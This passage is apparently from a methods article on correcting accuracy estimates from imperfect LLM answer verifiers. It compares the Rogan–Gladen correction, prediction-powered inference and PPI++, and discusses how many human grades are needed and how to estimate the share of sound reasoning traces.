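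When the error rates differ, the correction divides the mismatch by J, so the mismatch grows more when the verifier is weak. Estimating the rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the new interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler therefore recommends estimating J for each group and reporting the difference between the two values before applying one correction to both. In a corruption experiment, the groups would be the altered and unaltered conditions.

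A shared correction can mislead even when the interval for this difference includes zero. In mathematics, the interval included zero and Gemma led by 0.3 points, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind with apparent confidence. J can also be equal when the error rates differ. If sensitivity falls from 0.95 to 0.85 while specificity rises from 0.90 to 1, J stays at 0.85, but an accuracy of 0.70 appears as 0.595 instead of 0.695. It is safer to compare sensitivity and specificity separately, and Fiedler recommends reporting both.

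### How many answers people need to grade

Correcting an accuracy adds uncertainty, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected accuracy as

[p'(1 − p')/n + (1 − p)²c(1 − c)/m₀ + p²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

where *n* is the number of answers with only the verifier's verdict, m₀ is the number that people graded as wrong, and m₁ is the number they graded as right. A small J in the denominator makes the variance very large.

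In the unaltered condition above, with 1,000 ungraded answers and 100 graded ones (50 right and 50 wrong), the 95% margin is about 7 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of sensitivity, because most answers are right. Splitting the 100 graded answers into about 82 right and 18 wrong, following a rule from Lee and colleagues, would reduce the margin to about 6 points. An experimenter who wants a precise estimate of specificity needs more wrong answers than this split provides.

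Human grades alone sometimes give a more precise estimate of accuracy than a verifier corrected with those grades. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods. Their formula implies that when the verifier's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction can be more precise only if both exceed about 85%. If true accuracy is 90%, both must exceed about 93%. The researchers tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two responses is better, and none was good enough to beat human grades alone.

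### Prediction-powered inference

A newer approach, prediction-powered inference, treats the verifier's verdict as a rough prediction of the human grade. The experimenter calculates the verifier's average excess over the human grades in the graded sample, then subtracts it from the acceptance rate for the remaining answers:

estimated accuracy = acceptance rate on ungraded answers − average of (verdict − human grade)

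Verdicts and grades each count as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In the kappa example, the verifier accepted 92% of the graded answers and people accepted 90%, so the verifier's rate was 2 percentage points too high. If it accepts 91% of the ungraded answers from the same condition, subtracting those 2 points gives an estimate that 89% are right. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 88%.

A variant called PPI++ starts from the human grades and uses the verdicts to adjust them:

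estimated accuracy = human acceptance rate + λ(acceptance rate on ungraded answers − acceptance rate on graded answers)

The experimenter chooses λ to minimise the variance. Setting λ to 1 gives the formula above. If the verifier is poor, the best λ is close to 0, and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human grades.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. For right-or-wrong verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ reaches the smallest variance possible in their set-up. With a sensitivity of 0.95, a specificity of 0.90, a true accuracy of 0.90, 100 randomly chosen graded answers and 10,000 ungraded ones, their formulas give these 95% margins:

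| Method | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human grades alone | ±5.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±5.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.6 |
| PPI++ | ±3.9 |

Here PPI++ is about as precise as 220 human grades alone. This advantage depends on the graded answers being a random sample of the condition being measured. If the verifier accepts 70% of answers in an altered condition and the experimenter subtracts the 2-point excess found in the unaltered condition, the estimate is 68%. If sensitivity and specificity have not changed, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives the correct figure of about 52%. The excess is larger in the altered condition because there are more wrong answers for the verifier to accept.

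Lee and colleagues chose the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason, since it remains valid when only the share of right answers changes. It fails when the verifier's error rates also change, as they may after a corruption. Neither method removes the need to grade a fresh sample from each condition. With such samples, PPI++ is usually the better choice. In Fiedler's biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, putting it at about 15 points.

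### Estimating how many traces are sound

All these corrections estimate whatever the human labels measure, so if people grade only answers, the result is an estimate of answer accuracy, not of sound reasoning. In the physics data, 154 of the 237 traces (65%) had correct answers, but only 130 (55%) were sound. A perfect answer verifier would accept 65% of the traces, and the Rogan–Gladen correction would leave that figure unchanged because the verifier would make no mistakes about answers.

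To estimate the share of sound traces, people have to grade the reasoning in a random sample. The experimenter can then use prediction-powered inference with the answer verdict, or a judge's verdict, as the rough prediction. In the physics data, a large enough graded sample would reveal the 10-point difference between the share of right answers and the share of sound traces.

The experimenter cannot assume that a difference like this, measured on unaltered traces, also holds for altered ones. If the grading rules count any false claim as a flaw, no trace with an inserted error is sound, so the difference equals the whole pass rate. Under more lenient rules, the difference depends on how often models correct the error or reach the right answer some other way. The experimenter therefore needs to grade a separate sample of reasoning in each condition. This will take more work than grading a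 sample of answers, and the labels will be less certain.
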